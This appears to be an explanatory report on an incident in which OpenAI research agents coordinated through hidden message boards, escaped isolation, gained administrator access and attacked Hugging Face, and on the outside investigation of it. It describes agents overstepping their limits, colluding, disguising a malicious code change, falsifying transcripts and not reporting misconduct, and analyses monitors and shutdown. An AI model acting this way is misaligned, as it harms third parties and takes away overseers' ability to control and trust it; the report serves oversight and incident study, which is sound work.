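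For the same reason, it is uncertain how much the group added to its members' abilities. The investigators believe it reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required at least two agents, because the results arrived only after the first agent had stopped. But nobody compared the group with the same number of isolated agents, and the investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

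### Who could stop the agents

The coordinator directed work without controlling the agents that did it. It could ask an agent to run an experiment, but it couldn't extend that agent's budget or force it to comply. OpenAI had most of the powers an auditor would list, because it had started the agents, given them their tasks and supplied their compute. It could also stop them all, but it didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face.

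OpenAI used this power after a security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. According to OpenAI, staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company may therefore be able to stop any of its agents without having a complete list of them.

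Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know which one. This was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access to its systems on 13 July, which it could do without knowing who ran the agents.

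On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of the material that the stopped agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. An earlier board had been deleted on 6 July, but agents created another within days. OpenAI found that the research model had learned to use such channels during training, so a lasting remedy had to include changes to the training. For these reasons, a regulator would have done better to designate OpenAI than the coordinator, whose transcript ends around 12 July.

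### Warning signs before 11 July

The timeline below combines the two reports. The third column suggests an indicator that an operator could have used at each point.

| Date | What happened | Possible indicator | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | Any message between isolated agents | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a route OpenAI hadn't intended | Unexpected outside traffic | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
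| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to a shared server | New permissions | Staff found the intrusion on 5 July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | The alert itself | Staff linked it to ExploitGym and a message board, but advised that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic made the server unavailable | Sudden rise in traffic | Staff took the server offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
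| 8–9 July | A new board attracted 53 agents and 1,188 messages in three hours | Dense new cluster in the interaction graph | None reported |
| 9 July | One agent sent about 20% of assignments | Concentrated influence | None reported |
| 10 July | An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials | New credentials available to a group | None reported |

The most useful indicator would have been any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated. There should be no such messages, so an operator wouldn't need to decide how many are normal. This indicator could have triggered an alert two months before the attack. Measuring the coordinator's influence would have given a warning only on 9 July, and only if someone was already collecting the messages.

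Several warnings did reach OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. It also describes a failure that better detection would not have fixed: in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the board, although staff had linked it to the alert on 27 June.

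In its report, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system reads agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write down before they act. OpenAI had previously concentrated this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents.

This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after studying the incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the new system produces. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

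An operator shouldn't rely on agents to report problems. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. METR took no payment, though the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

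OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower period of 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May, and OpenAI's safeguards and response were also out of scope. The investigators therefore could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

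OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had included more than 100. According to the public version, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement is a useful safeguard, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

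The investigators also had to trust an AI model that had taken part in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts were too long to read by hand in the time available, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on this model. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, they did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but say they might not have detected them.

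They argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI. A partial remedy would be to have another company's model analyse a sample of the transcripts and have people read those on which the two models disagreed. This would still miss errors that both models made.

Another criticism is that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and might go easy on them. The investigators partly concede this. They knew that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims, and say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked.

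The three visits support that reply, but they also show how much depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the work had ended there, the investigators would not have known that agents had falsified transcripts. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because the full one would take too long to assemble. It offered a more complete set only after its own check had confirmed how much was missing. A regulator commissioning a similar investigation could avoid this dependence by requiring the company to supply all relevant transcripts and having the investigators test their completeness with a random sample of messages before the analysis begins.
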